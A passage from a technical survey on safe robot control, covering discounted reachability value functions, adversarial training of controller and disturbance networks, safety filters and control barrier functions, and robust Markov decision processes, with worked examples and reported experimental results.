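Training programs therefore usually start with a lower $\gamma$ and raise it towards 1. Another remedy is to discount in a way that preserves the sign of the value. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues, 2026) does this by multiplying the margin at each future time by a factor that decays with time, then taking the extreme of these products along the path. For avoidance in discrete time, without a disturbance, this gives $V(x)=\min\{g(x),\ \gamma\max_u V(x')\}$, which is also a contraction. In the chain above with $\gamma=0.9$, the first state's value is $-0.081$, which has the correct sign.

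Like the other kind of discounting, this version loses information about late failures. When the horizon is infinite and the system stays safe for ever, the discounted margins shrink towards zero, so every safe state has a value of exactly 0, while a state that fails after 100 steps has a value only slightly below 0. The exact solution separates the two, but a neural network with small errors cannot do so reliably.

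### Reach-avoid problems err on the cautious side

The direction of the error reverses when the controller has to reach a target as well as avoid failure. Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021), in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, use the same idea of a run that may end at any step. If it ends now, the controller succeeds only if it is already in the target and has not failed. In the sign convention used here, with an adversary included, the equation is

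$$V(x)=(1-\gamma)\min\{\ell(x),g(x)\}+\gamma\min\Big\{g(x),\max\big\{\ell(x),\max_{u\in U}\min_{d\in D}V(f(x,u,d))\big\}\Big\}$$

The true reach-avoid value is never below $\min\{\ell(x),g(x)\}$, so mixing that term in can only lower the value. Hsu and colleagues prove that the discounted set of successful states lies inside the true one, grows with $\gamma$ and, under mild conditions, approaches the true set as $\gamma$ goes to 1. For example, suppose the system starts in a state with $\ell=-1$, moves in one step to a target state with $\ell=0.1$ and stays there, far from failure throughout. The true value of the first state is 0.1. With $\gamma=0.9$ the discounted value is $-0.1+0.09=-0.01$, which wrongly indicates that the controller will not reach the target. With $\gamma=0.99$ it is 0.089.

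This guarantee holds for the exact solution, but it did not hold for trained networks. Hsu and colleagues measured how often the learned policy failed where the network had predicted success. The rates were 6.6% and 7.9% for two simulated cars with three state variables, 20% for a lunar lander with six, and 23.3% for a game between two cars, also with six. The network's errors were much larger than the safety margin that the discount provided.

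Such errors arise partly because each update carries information about a failure back by only one step. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *λ-Reachability*, measured this effect on a humanoid robot with 37 degrees of freedom, using a fixed walking policy and no adversary. After 2,000 training steps, a network trained with Fisac's discounted equation classified between 49% and 60% of the states that led to failure as safe. Removing the discount while keeping one-step updates gave almost the same figures (47% to 60%), so the discount was not the main cause. When Chen and colleagues instead took the worst margin over a random number of future steps, 100 on average before truncation, the rate fell to between 0.2% and 6.5%. The improvement was smaller on the real robot, where the rate fell from 72% to 31% in a test with balls thrown at it.

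### Improving one policy at a time

An exact algorithm for the discounted game is a useful standard against which to judge the neural versions. The policy iteration of Li and colleagues alternates two steps. In the evaluation step, the algorithm fixes the controller's policy $\pi_k$ and computes its value $V^{\pi_k}$ against the worst disturbances by solving

$$V^{\pi_k}(x)=(1-\gamma)g(x)+\gamma\min\Big\{g(x),\ \min_{d\in D}V^{\pi_k}\big(f(x,\pi_k(x),d)\big)\Big\}$$

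In the improvement step, it chooses for every state the action whose worst next state has the highest value:

$$\pi_{k+1}(x)\in\arg\max_{u\in U}\ \min_{d\in D}\ V^{\pi_k}\big(f(x,u,d)\big)$$

For example, suppose a robot moves on the integers from −3 to 3 according to $x'=x+u+d$, where the control $u$ and the disturbance $d$ can each be −1, 0 or 1. The margin is $2-|x|$, and a robot that reaches ±3 has failed and stays there. The first policy always chooses $u=0$, so the adversary can push the robot to ±3 from any position. With $\gamma=0.9$, the values are as follows.

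| Distance from 0 | Margin | Value of doing nothing | Improved action | Value of improved policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | −0.439 | stay | 1.1 |
| 1 | 1 | −0.71 | towards 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.9 | towards 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −1 | −1 | none helps | −1 |

At distance 2, doing nothing lets the adversary push the robot to distance 3, where the value is −1. Moving inwards means that the worst next state is again at distance 2, whose value is −0.9, so the algorithm prefers to move inwards. One improvement takes the safe set from empty to all five non-failing states. Without the discount, the do-nothing policy would have a value of −1 in every state, every action would look equally bad, and the algorithm could stop there. (The discount also overstates the value at 0 slightly, since the true value is 1.)

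Li and colleagues prove that the values never fall from one round to the next. By construction, one update with the new policy's own equation gives a function at least as high as $V^{\pi_k}$. The update preserves order, meaning that a higher input never gives a lower output, so applying it again cannot lower the result. Because the update is a contraction, the repetitions converge to $V^{\pi_{k+1}}$, and therefore

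$$V^{\pi_k}\ \le\ V^{\pi_{k+1}}\ \le\ V_\gamma$$

With finitely many states and actions, there are finitely many policies, so the values stop rising after a finite number of rounds. No action then improves on the current policy, and its value satisfies the discounted Isaacs equation, which has only one solution. Because the values rise until then, the estimated safe set grows from round to round, whereas in the elimination method it shrinks.

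The algorithm converges to $V_\gamma$ rather than $V$, so its safe set may still be too large. In a finite system, the set is exact once $\gamma$ is close enough to 1, because safe states never get a negative value and the values of the finitely many unsafe states all become negative as $\gamma$ approaches 1. The proof does not establish how close $\gamma$ must be.

### Replacing the exact steps with three networks

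For continuous states and actions, Li and colleagues use an actor-critic version with three networks. The controller network outputs an action for each state, the adversary network outputs a disturbance, and the critic $Q(x,u,d)$ estimates the safety value after a particular action and disturbance. The program stores simulated transitions and trains the critic towards the target

$$(1-\gamma)\,g(x)+\gamma\min\big\{g(x),\ Q(x',u',d')\big\}$$

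where $u'$ and $d'$ are what the two players would do at the next state. It then changes the controller's parameters in the direction that raises $Q$ and the adversary's in the direction that lowers it. Because $Q$ takes $u$ and $d$ as inputs, the program can compute these directions without a formula for the system's dynamics.

Li and colleagues tested the method on the double integrator with the same bounds as the cart in the previous section. They plotted the boundary of the learned set over the true one, with and without disturbances, and reported that the two "match well". They gave no error figure, so it is unclear how many unsafe states the learned set included. The double integrator also has only two state variables, and a grid can solve it easily. (They go on to use the learned set to constrain a policy that pursues reward.)

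The monotone convergence proof does not cover the three-network version. Policy iteration finds the worst disturbance exactly before it changes the controller, while the neural algorithm takes a small step with each network and never finishes the evaluation. Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026) describe the difficulty in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, for a related algorithm that also optimizes reward. The discounted safety update is a contraction for a fixed policy. When the policy changes along with the critic, a tiny change in one estimate can switch the preferred action and make the policy's safety value jump, and their analysis no longer guarantees a contraction.

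### ISAACS: training against past opponents

Two networks that train only against each other can keep cycling through the same strategies. If the adversary pushes a robot to the left, the controller learns to lean right. The adversary then switches to pushing right, and the controller learns to lean left and may lose its defence against the first push. Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac (2023) counter this in *ISAACS* with a leaderboard of past players.

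Training begins with a controller that has not been exposed to disturbances and an adversary trained to attack that fixed controller. The two then train together. For each simulated episode, the program draws a starting state and picks an adversary from the leaderboard, favouring those that have caused the most failures. It updates the critic and the current adversary at every gradient step, but the controller only at every $\tau$-th step. This lets the adversary adapt to a controller that stays fixed between updates, which imitates the order of moves in $\max_u\min_d$. From time to time, the program adds the current controller and adversary to the leaderboard, plays every controller against every adversary, and drops the worst performers if the leaderboard is full.

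Hsu and colleagues tested ISAACS on a simulated race car with five state variables, just small enough for a grid solution with 91 million cells. The controller was much more robust than one trained with randomly drawn disturbances. When ISAACS trained with the largest disturbance bound, its controller came close to the grid solution's optimal policy. The comparison with the grid also measured the errors of each network:

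- The critic had a false-safe rate of 1.4% and a false-unsafe rate of 20.4%.
- The controller failed against the grid solution's worst disturbance from 10.4% of the states that an optimal controller could keep safe.
- The trained adversary failed to defeat the controller from 12% of the states where the true worst disturbance did.

The critic's errors were mostly cautious. Discounting alone makes the exact solution too optimistic, so the cautious errors must have come from other parts of the training, such as an imperfect controller or the random exploration built into the policies. The adversary's errors are more dangerous, because someone who tests the controller only against this adversary will conclude that some unsafe states are safe.

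### MAGICS: unequal learning rates and a leading critic

The leaderboard is a practical device with no proof that training converges. *MAGICS* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) proves convergence for a different scheme, which treats training as a Stackelberg game. In such a game, a leader commits to a choice, taking the followers' responses into account. Here the critic leads, the controller follows, and the adversary moves last.

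Between the two players, the method relies on unequal learning rates. Let $J(\theta,\psi)$ be the payoff, with controller parameters $\theta$ and adversary parameters $\psi$. At each step, with all gradients taken at the current parameters,

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\alpha\,\nabla_\theta J,\qquad \psi\leftarrow\psi-\tau\alpha\,\nabla_\psi J$$

so the adversary learns $\tau$ times as fast as the controller. A payoff with one parameter per player shows why this can matter: $J=\theta^2+2\theta\psi+\tfrac12\psi^2$. For a given $\theta$, the adversary's best response is $\psi=-2\theta$, which makes the payoff $-\theta^2$. The controller's best choice is therefore $\theta=0$. But if $\psi$ stays at 0, the payoff is $\theta^2$ and the controller gains by moving away from 0. With equal learning rates and small steps, the parameters spiral outwards. With $\tau$ above 2, the adversary responds quickly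 enough to make the controller's moves unprofitable, and the parameters converge to zero.

The point $(0,0)$ is a local minimax equilibrium, meaning that the adversary cannot lower the payoff by a small change, and the controller cannot raise it by a small change once the adversary has responded. Wang and colleagues prove that MAGICS converges to such an equilibrium if training starts close enough to it and $\tau$ exceeds some finite threshold. The gradients must also be smooth, the sampling noise must average out, and the critic's learning rate must become negligible compared with the players'. When $\tau$ is large enough, non-equilibrium points where all gradients vanish become unstable, so a small perturbation is enough to leave them. The threshold depends on the shape of the payoff near the equilibrium, which the designer does not know before training.

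The critic in MAGICS learns slowly, whereas in the scheme of Rao and colleagues the safety critic learns fastest so that it can keep up with the policy. The gradient of the MAGICS critic instead includes a correction for how both players would respond to a change in the critic. The correction requires second derivatives and increases the computation per gradient step by a factor of about 5.5 in one version of the algorithm and 10.5 in the other. An approximation lowers the second factor to 1.8, but the convergence proof assumes the exact correction.

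In simulated games, the controller had to hold a pendulum upright while the adversary tried to knock it over. In the version based on the A2C algorithm, the MAGICS controller won between 67% and 79% of its games, depending on the adversary, and the baseline controller with equal learning rates won between 53% and 60%. A controller trained with unequal rates but without the critic's correction won only 36% to 41%, so unequal rates alone did not help in this test. The MAGICS adversary was not always the most dangerous, since the baseline controller won 59.6% of its games against it and 53.0% against its own adversary. In the version based on the SAC algorithm, the baseline controller won 61% of its games against the MAGICS adversary and 80% against its own, so the MAGICS adversary was clearly stronger.

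Wang and colleagues then used MAGICS to train a safety policy for a four-legged robot with a 36-dimensional state, using 1.5 million simulated steps and pulls of up to 50 newtons. In a physical test, a person tugged the robot from different angles while a safety filter could switch to the learned policy. The robot with the MAGICS policy stayed up for all 25 seconds under pulls that peaked above 120 newtons. A robot with an ISAACS policy, trained for the same number of steps with the same force limit, fell under pulls that peaked below 120 newtons.

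This is encouraging evidence that adversarial training can carry over to hardware for systems too large for grid-based methods. The comparison between the two methods is weak, however, because a person applied the forces by hand and the two robots did not face the same sequence of pulls. The peak force was also more than twice the training limit, which put it outside the disturbance set.

### What a local equilibrium leaves unproved

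Convergence to a local equilibrium rules out only small improvements. An adversary that has learned to push a walking robot sideways may have converged because slightly stronger, weaker or later pushes all do less harm, even if a different attack, such as pulling a foot backwards in mid-step, would bring the robot down. The proof also does not guarantee that the safety value at the equilibrium is positive, so a controller that lets the robot fall from every starting state can be at a local equilibrium too.

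The payoff in MAGICS is an average over the states in the training data. A pair of policies can be in equilibrium on that average even if the controller fails from some rare state where a better controller would keep the system safe. State-wise safety requires the controller to keep the system safe from every state in the claimed safe set.

A weak controller and a weak adversary cause errors in opposite directions. For a controller policy $\pi$ and a trained adversary $\mu$, let $V^{\pi,\mu}$ be the smallest margin when the two play each other, and let $V^\pi$ be the smallest margin against the worst adversary. Without discounting,

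$$V^{\pi}(x)\le V^{\pi,\mu}(x)\qquad\text{and}\qquad V^{\pi}(x)\le V(x)$$

If the controller is poor, $V^\pi$ is lower than necessary and the estimated safe set is too small, which is inconvenient but harmless. If the adversary is poor, $V^{\pi,\mu}$ is too high and the estimated safe set includes unsafe states. A simulation against a trained adversary can therefore prove that a controller is unsafe from some state, but not that it is safe.

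Hsu and colleagues observed this gap in a game between two cars, where an attacker tries to reach a target before a defender catches it. They took starting states from which the learned attacker had beaten the learned defender, and replaced the defender with a search over 59,049 fixed sequences of steering commands. In 33% of the sampled states, the search found a sequence that stopped the attacker. Some of these sequences began with an unintuitive turn that led the cars into states that were rare in training. Because of such gaps, ISAACS keeps the trained controller at run time but checks its planned fallback against every disturbance in $D$, instead of relying on the trained adversary.

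## Safety filters that override unsafe actions

A robot that always follows its fallback policy may stay upright but never deliver a parcel. Designers therefore pair the fallback policy with a task policy to maximize reward, and put a safety filter between the task policy and the motors. At every control step, the filter tests the task policy's proposed action and changes it if the action could lead to failure. The test depends on the robot and the disturbance set but not on the task, so the same filter can protect the robot whether it is controlled by a trained network, an untrained one or a person with a joystick.

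### Switching to the fallback at the last moment

The simplest filter uses the safety value $V$ directly. It passes the task action $u_{\text{task}}$ if the worst next state is still safe, and otherwise applies the fallback action:

$$u=\begin{cases}u_{\text{task}} & \text{if } \min_{d\in D}V\big(f(x,u_{\text{task}},d)\big)\ge 0\\[2pt] \pi_{\text{safe}}(x) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The fallback policy $\pi_{\text{safe}}$ picks the action whose worst next state has the highest value. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* applies the same rule inside a learned model of the environment.

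With the exact value function, this filter keeps the system safe forever if it starts in the maximal robust safe set. Suppose $V(x)\ge 0$. If the filter passes the task action, the test guarantees that $V(x')\ge 0$ for every $d\in D$. If it overrides the action, the fallback attains $\max_u\min_d V(f(x,u,d))$, which by the Isaacs equation is at least $V(x)$, so again $V(x')\ge 0$. The same argument applies at every later state. Since $g$ is never lower than $V$, the system never fails, whatever the task policy.

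Control theorists call this filter least restrictive because it overrides an action only when some disturbance in $D$ would take the system to a state with $V<0$, from which no policy can guarantee safety.

For example, the system $x'=x+u+d$, with $|u|\le 1$ and $|d|\le 0.5$, fails when $|x|>2$. The controller can always return the state to within 0.5 of zero but cannot hold it any closer, so $V(x)=\min\{1.5,\,2-|x|\}$. Suppose the task policy always chooses $u=1$ and the actual disturbance is always zero. At $x=0$, the worst next state is 1.5, so the filter allows the action and the state moves to 1. At $x=1$, the same action could take the state to 2.5, so the fallback takes over and returns the state to 0. The system then alternates between 0 and 1 forever.

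Engineers call this rapid switching "chattering." It wears out motors and can stop a walking robot from making progress, although the guarantee still holds. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) adds that a switching filter needs enough lead time to cover sensing and switching delays, as well as rules for returning control to the task policy without excessive switching.

In *ISAACS*, Hsu and colleagues describe a variant of the filter that tests the current state instead of the next one. It passes the task action whenever $V(x)\ge\varepsilon$, where the threshold $\varepsilon$ is slightly above zero to allow for numerical errors and delays. This is reasonable when $V$ changes little in one step. In the example above, however, a single step can lower $V$ by 1.5, so a threshold of 0.05 would let the task policy drive the system into failure.

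Making a smaller correction to the task action reduces the jolts. *One Filter to Deploy Them All* (Lin, Peng and Bansal, 2024) presents a filter for a four-legged robot that leaves the task policy alone while $V>0$. When $V$ reaches zero, the filter picks the control closest to the proposed one that keeps $V$ from falling further. It uses a simplified model of the robot, treats the model's errors as a disturbance, and estimates the size of $D$ from recent motion. The filter still waits until the state reaches the edge of the safe set, which leaves little room for errors in $V$.

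### Limiting how fast the margin can shrink

A control barrier function $h$ makes the filter intervene earlier and more gently. It is nonnegative on a set $\Omega$ that contains no failures, and the filter limits how much $h$ may fall in one step. In the robust version, every state in $\Omega$ must have an action that respects the limit whatever the disturbance does:

$$\max_{u\in U}\ \min_{d\in D}\ h\big(f(x,u,d)\big)\ \ge\ \beta\big(h(x)\big)\qquad\text{for all }x\in\Omega$$

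Here $\beta$ is an increasing function with $\beta(0)=0$, and usually $\beta(r)\le r$. For example, if $\beta(r)=r/2$, $h$ can lose at most half its value per step. It can approach zero but never become negative, so the system never leaves $\Omega$.

The continuous-time condition instead limits how fast $h$ can fall, requiring $\max_u\min_d \nabla h\cdot f(x,u,d)\ge-\alpha(h(x))$ for an increasing function $\alpha$ with $\alpha(0)=0$. With $\alpha(h)=\kappa h$, $h$ can fall no faster than $e^{-\kappa t}$. For $\kappa=1$ per second and a control step of 0.1 seconds, $h$ can fall by at most about 9.5% per step.

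At run time, the filter looks for the permitted action closest to the task action:

$$\min_{u\in U}\ \|u-u_{\text{task}}\|^2\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \min_{d\in D}h\big(f(x,u,d)\big)\ge\beta\big(h(x)\big)$$

In continuous time, if the control enters the dynamics linearly and the disturbance has a simple form, the constraint is linear in $u$. The problem is then a quadratic program, which a small processor can solve at every control step.

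In the example, using $V$ as the barrier function with $\beta(r)=r/2$ removes the chattering. The table lists the state at each step when the task policy always pushes right and the real disturbance is zero.

| Step | Least-restrictive filter | Barrier filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.875 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.94 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.97 |

The barrier filter lets the state approach 1 and stay there. If the disturbance pushes right with 0.5 at every step, $V$ falls from 1.5 to 0.75, 0.375 and so on, and the state approaches 2 without passing it. The function $\beta$ determines how cautious the filter is. With no actual disturbance, the state would settle at about 1.44 for $\beta(r)=0.1r$ and stay at 0 for $\beta(r)=r$.

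### Why hand-built barriers protect a smaller set

To use a barrier filter, a designer must find a formula for $h$ and prove that the condition holds throughout $\Omega$. *Robust Dynamic Safety Margins are Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2026) proves that, under some additional conditions, any smooth function that describes a robustly invariant set can serve as $h$. Such a function is hard to find for a large set, because simple formulas rarely match the shape of the maximal robustly invariant set.

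For the cart on a track from −2 to 2, with control up to 1 and disturbance up to 0.5, a simple candidate for a robust barrier function is $h(x,v)=1-x^2/4-v^2$. When the cart moves right, full braking against the worst disturbance changes $h$ at the rate $v(1-x/2)$, which is never negative on the track. By symmetry the same holds for leftward motion, so $h$ is valid. The filter keeps the cart's state inside an ellipse of area 6.3, while the maximal robust safe set has an area of about 10.7. At the centre of the track, the filter limits the speed to 1, although speeds up to 1.41 are safe.

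The way a design handles the disturbance often shrinks the set further. *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* describes many designs that evaluate the condition without a disturbance and then subtract an upper bound on the disturbance's effect. For the ellipse, that effect is at most $|v|$, so a designer might subtract 1 everywhere. The condition would then fail at $x=2$, $v=0$, where the cart is at rest and the disturbance has no immediate effect on $h$.

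The disturbance set can also cause excessive caution, because it allows the worst push at every instant. *LEAP-CBF* (2026) instead limits the disturbance's total effort over time. Its barrier compares the remaining effort with the least effort that would make the fallback policy fail. If the limit is 8 units and the disturbance has used 4, the robot is safe when failure would take 5, because only 4 remain. This suits a robot that may receive a few hard shoves but not an endless series of them, though the filter must track how much effort the disturbance has used.

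### Using the safety value as the barrier

In discrete time, the safety value $V$ is itself a robust barrier function for the whole maximal robust safe set. By the Isaacs equation, the best action keeps the worst-case next value at least $V(x)$, and therefore at least $\beta(V(x))$ for any $\beta$ with $\beta(r)\le r$. In continuous time, the barrier condition uses the gradient of $V$, which is undefined at any kinks in $V$. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) calls the value function only a candidate barrier function in that setting.

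A filter based on $V$ still has to evaluate $V(f(x,u,d))$ for many possible actions, which takes a model of the dynamics. For a walking robot whose feet keep hitting the ground, there is no convenient formula for $f$. *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* avoids the problem by using the function that the critic learns in adversarial training:

$$Q(x,u,d)=\min\big\{g(x),\,V\big(f(x,u,d)\big)\big\}$$

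The resulting filter, called a robust Q-CBF, chooses the action closest to $u_{\text{task}}$ that satisfies

$$\min_{d\in D}Q(x,u,d)\ \ge\ \beta\big(V(x)\big)$$

For states in the maximal robust safe set, the $Q$ constraint is equivalent to the barrier condition with $h=V$. Any action that satisfies the $Q$ constraint also satisfies the barrier condition, because $Q$ never exceeds $V(x')$. Conversely, $g(x)\ge V(x)\ge\beta(V(x))$, so the $g(x)$ term always meets the bound, and any action that satisfies the barrier condition also satisfies the $Q$ constraint.

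The optimisation problem also has a solution at every step, a property called recursive feasibility. The fallback action always satisfies the constraint because its worst $Q$ equals $V(x)$. Any other permitted action leads to $V(x')\ge\beta(V(x))\ge 0$, so the next state is also in the safe set and has a permitted action. Without recursive feasibility, the filter could allow an action that leaves no safe option one step later.

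The filter can evaluate the constraint without an explicit dynamics model, because it can test an action with a few evaluations of the trained networks. *Safety with Agency* (2025) introduced a version without disturbances to assist human racing drivers.

The neural filter replaces both optimisations with approximations. For the minimum over $d$, it uses the output of an adversary network that takes the state and the proposed action as input. An adversary trained against one fallback policy may respond poorly to the other actions the filter evaluates, so the program trains it further against controllers saved from several training runs. For the search over $u$, the filter in *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) takes a fixed number of gradient steps towards a nearby action that the critic rates as safe, and applies the fallback if it finds none.

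These approximations weaken the guarantee considerably. *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* proves only that an action satisfying the constraint under the trained adversary also satisfies it under adversaries with slightly different network parameters, so an entirely different attack may still succeed. The proof also assumes that the trained adversary is locally optimal.

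### A pendulum and a simulated quadruped

The same paper tests the filter on a pendulum that must stay within 60 degrees of upright, under a bounded control and a bounded disturbance. It compares the learned safe set with a grid solution and with the sets of two hand-built barriers. One is a valid barrier function, and the other is only a heuristic because it ignores the control limit. The learned set nearly matched the grid solution and was much larger than the sets of the hand-built barriers.

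The hand-built barriers are stricter than the pendulum's equations require. At the upright position, the heuristic barrier allows an angular speed of up to 0.5 radians per second and the valid one up to 0.98, but full braking can stop the pendulum in time from about 3.0, even against the worst disturbance. In simulation, trajectories started near the edge of each filter's own set and faced a disturbance computed to be the worst for that filter. All three filters kept all 20 of their trajectories safe, so the learned filter's advantage was its larger set.

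The larger experiment uses a simulated Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot with 36 state variables and 12 control inputs. A simple task policy walks it to the right while an adversary pushes its torso with a force of up to 50 newtons, choosing the direction and point of contact. A trial counts as a failure if a monitored corner of the torso comes within 10 centimetres of the ground. The robot stayed safe in 100% of 50 trials with the Q-CBF, 38% with the least-restrictive filter and 16% with no filter.

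The least-restrictive filter did badly because it acted so late. A small error in the learned value can delay the switch until the fallback can no longer recover. The filter also chattered between the task policy and the fallback, and often kept the robot from moving forward. The Q-CBF made much smaller changes to the task policy's actions.

All 50 trials were safe, but this result is still statistically compatible with a failure rate of up to about 6%. The adversary that attacked the robot was also the same network that the Q-CBF used to predict attacks, so an adversary trained specifically to defeat this filter would be a harder test.

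### Checking the fallback against every disturbance

Rollout filters use simulation at run time instead of the critic's estimate. They simulate the task action followed by the fallback policy, and allow the action if the simulation ends well. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) reviews three families of rollout filters (backup control barrier functions, model predictive shielding and gatekeeper) and compares the states in which each one leaves the task policy unchanged.

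The filter in ISAACS checks the simulated future against all disturbances in $D$ at once:

1. It simulates the task action for one step and the trained fallback for the next $H$ steps, with no disturbance. This gives a reference path.
2. It computes a feedback rule that steers the robot back towards the path after a push.
3. For every step, it computes a forward-reachable set, which contains all deviations from the path that disturbances in $D$ can cause under this feedback. The sets also cover the error from approximating the dynamics as linear near the path.
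4. It passes the task action if none of these sets touches the failure set when placed around the path, and if the feedback stays within the control limits. Otherwise the robot continues with the plan from the last successful check.

The feedback in step 2 keeps the sets small, but it uses some of the control range. In the system $x'=x+u+d$, a robot that follows its plan without feedback can drift another 0.5 off course at each step, or 2 after four steps. If it cancels each deviation at the next step, the deviation never exceeds 0.5. This correction can require half of the available control, which leaves the other half for the reference path.

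After a successful check, the robot is safe for at least $H+1$ steps under any disturbance in $D$, and each new success renews the guarantee. The guarantee extends indefinitely only if the reachable sets end inside a region where a known controller can keep the robot. It does not depend on how well the fallback has learned. A poor fallback fails more checks, so the filter intervenes more often, but unsafe plans still fail the check.

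Hsu and colleagues tested the filter on the simulated race car with five state variables, under the worst-case disturbance from the grid solution. They chose 395 starting states from which the task policy would crash but the trained fallback would not. With a horizon of 50 steps, or five seconds, the full check prevented every violation. Simulating a single match against the trained adversary kept 99% of runs safe, and switching to the fallback based on the sign of the critic's output kept 94% safe. Raising the critic's threshold from 0 to 0.05 also prevented every violation, but a designer would have to find the right threshold by experiment.

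A filter that runs the full check intervenes often. *Gameplay Filters* (Nguyen, Hsu et al., 2024) reports that the ISAACS filter overrode the task policy about five times as often as the optimal least-restrictive filter. Reachable sets are deliberately overestimated because each step must cover every possible earlier outcome, plus the approximation error. For a legged robot with 36 state variables, these sets could become so large that the filter would reject almost every action.

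### Simulating one match instead

The gameplay filter of Nguyen and colleagues simulates a single path on which the robot applies the task action first and the learned fallback afterwards, while the trained adversary attacks it throughout. The filter allows the task action if the simulated robot reaches a stable stance within three seconds without falling, because a simple controller can then hold it there. Otherwise, the filter uses the fallback. An ordinary processor core can run about 3.5 of these simulations per second with a full model of the robot.

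Requiring a stable stance matters when the filter simulates only a few steps ahead, because a filter that only checks for falls misses any that occur just after its horizon. In simulation experiments with short horizons, the robot fell more often with such a filter than with the task policy alone. Requiring a stable stance kept all runs safe even with a horizon of 10 steps, though the filter intervened more often.

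Nguyen and colleagues trained the filter on flat ground with forces of up to 50 newtons, then tested it on two real quadrupeds, a Ghost Robotics S40 and a Unitree Go2. A person pulled the robots with a rope as they walked. The S40 also crossed a slope and foam mounds, which the training had not included. The table lists the runs without a fall.

| Test | Gameplay filter | Critic-based filter | Manufacturer's controller | Task policy alone |
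|---|---|---|---|---|
| S40, pulls | 7 of 10 | 4 of 10 | not tested | 0 of 10 |
| S40, uneven terrain | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 | not tested | 5 of 10 |
| Go2, pulls | 8 of 10 | not tested | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

All five falls with the gameplay filter occurred in runs where the pull peaked above 50 newtons, outside the disturbance set. The lowest peak in a run with a fall was 52.7 newtons on the S40 and 104.4 on the Go2. With the critic-based filter, the S40 fell in a run that peaked at only 40 newtons. On the Go2, the gameplay filter made a crude hand-written walking policy perform roughly as well as the manufacturer's own controller. The filter made walking on the uneven terrain safer but slower. Successful runs took 41 seconds on average with the filter and 16 without it.

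A person with a rope is not a worst-case adversary, so Nguyen and colleagues also trained a new adversary in simulation to defeat the gameplay filter. The robot survived 3% of 1,000 matches against it, compared with 84% to 89% under random disturbances. It is unclear how many of the starting states any controller could have kept safe against this adversary. Even so, the result shows that success against random disturbances is a poor guide to performance in the worst case.

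The gap arises because the filter simulates only one of the possible futures. Even if the adversary had only two choices per step, a match of 300 steps would have about $2\times10^{90}$ possible disturbance sequences. As in any test against a trained adversary, a win does not prove safety, but if the simulator is accurate, a simulated fall shows that the filter had a real reason to intervene. Nguyen and colleagues advise against relying on the filter alone in a system where a failure would be catastrophic.

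### Keeping the task possible

A filter that only prevents failure can keep a robot safe by stopping it from doing its job. For instance, a quadruped that has to jump over a gap is safest if it stays on the near side. *Winning a Won Game* (Oh, Nguyen et al., 2026) extends the Q-CBF to tasks in which the robot must reach a target safely and never leave after first entering it.

Their filter uses the same two stages as the method of Chenevert and colleagues, with a safety value for each. The stay value $V_S$ is nonnegative where the robot can remain safely in the target forever, and the reach value $V_R$ is for reaching those states. The reach stage also treats entry into the rest of the target as a failure, so a robot that crosses the gap but lands too fast to steady itself has failed. The filter applies the Q-CBF constraint for $V_R$ until the robot can stay in the target, and the constraint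 for $V_S$ from then on.

Oh and colleagues prove that, if the values are exact, the filter keeps the task achievable against every disturbance in $D$ from almost every state where it was already achievable. There are exceptions because, on the edge of the target, the margin functions cannot distinguish good entries from bad ones. The proof assumes that these exceptions, which have $V_R=0$, take up no volume in the state space.

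Keeping a task achievable does not ensure that the robot completes it. A task policy could wait on the near side forever while remaining able to jump. *Value Functions for Temporal Logic* (2026) describes the same limitation for filters that enforce more complex sequences of goals, and shows that a deadline for each goal removes it.

In simulation, a Go2 had to cross a 25-centimetre gap while an adversary pushed it with up to 30 newtons. Oh and colleagues compared their filter with two others, one that only avoids failure and one that aims to reach the far side but need not stay safe there. They ran each filter for 1,000 episodes.

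| Filter | No failure | Reached the far side | Crossed and stayed safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid failure only | 85.6% | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| Reach and avoid | 63.4% | 87.4% | 63.3% |
| Reach, avoid and stay | 86.9% | 89.7% | 86.9% |

The task policy in this experiment could only walk, so the jump came entirely from the filter's corrections. The real robot also made the jump and landed safely. The new filter still failed in about 13% of the simulated episodes. The theorem rules out such failures from achievable starting states when the values are exact, but its guarantee does not cover learned values.

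Oh and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulated car races per filter, without disturbances. The avoid-only filter kept 98.2% of races free of collisions but left the car stuck behind a slower opponent, averaging one successful overtake per race. The reach-avoid-stay filter was almost as safe, at 98.0%, and averaged 9.6 overtakes. The reach-avoid filter averaged 3.6 overtakes, and only 56.8% of its races were free of collisions, partly because the car could pull ahead in a position where it was about to crash.

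## Robust Markov decision processes

A disturbance set specifies which disturbances can occur but not how likely they are. Suppose gusts push a drone into the wall in about 2% of its test flights through a corridor. If the set $D$ includes those gusts, a worst-case analysis assumes one on every flight and may rule out the corridor. A robust MDP keeps the probabilities but treats them as uncertain. The designer might specify that the chance of a collision is between 1% and 10%, then find the policy with the highest expected return under the least favourable probabilities in that range.

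Operations researchers studied such problems as early as 1973. The modern theory comes from Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, which appeared as a journal article in 2005, and from Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*. If $\mathcal P$ is the set of transition probabilities that the designer considers possible, the worst-case value of a policy $\pi$ is

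$$V^\pi(x)=\min_{p\in\mathcal P}\ J_p(\pi,x)$$

where $J_p(\pi,x)$ is the policy's expected discounted return when the system starts in $x$ and its transition probabilities are $p$.

### Choosing an uncertainty set

The simplest uncertainty set gives each transition probability an interval. Another common choice is a ball, which contains every distribution $p$ within a distance $\rho$ of a nominal distribution $p_0$, usually estimated from data or a simulator. There are several ways to measure the distance:

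- Total variation is the amount of probability that has to move to turn $p_0$ into $p$.
- The chi-squared distance is $\sum (p-p_0)^2/p_0$, summed over the possible next states.
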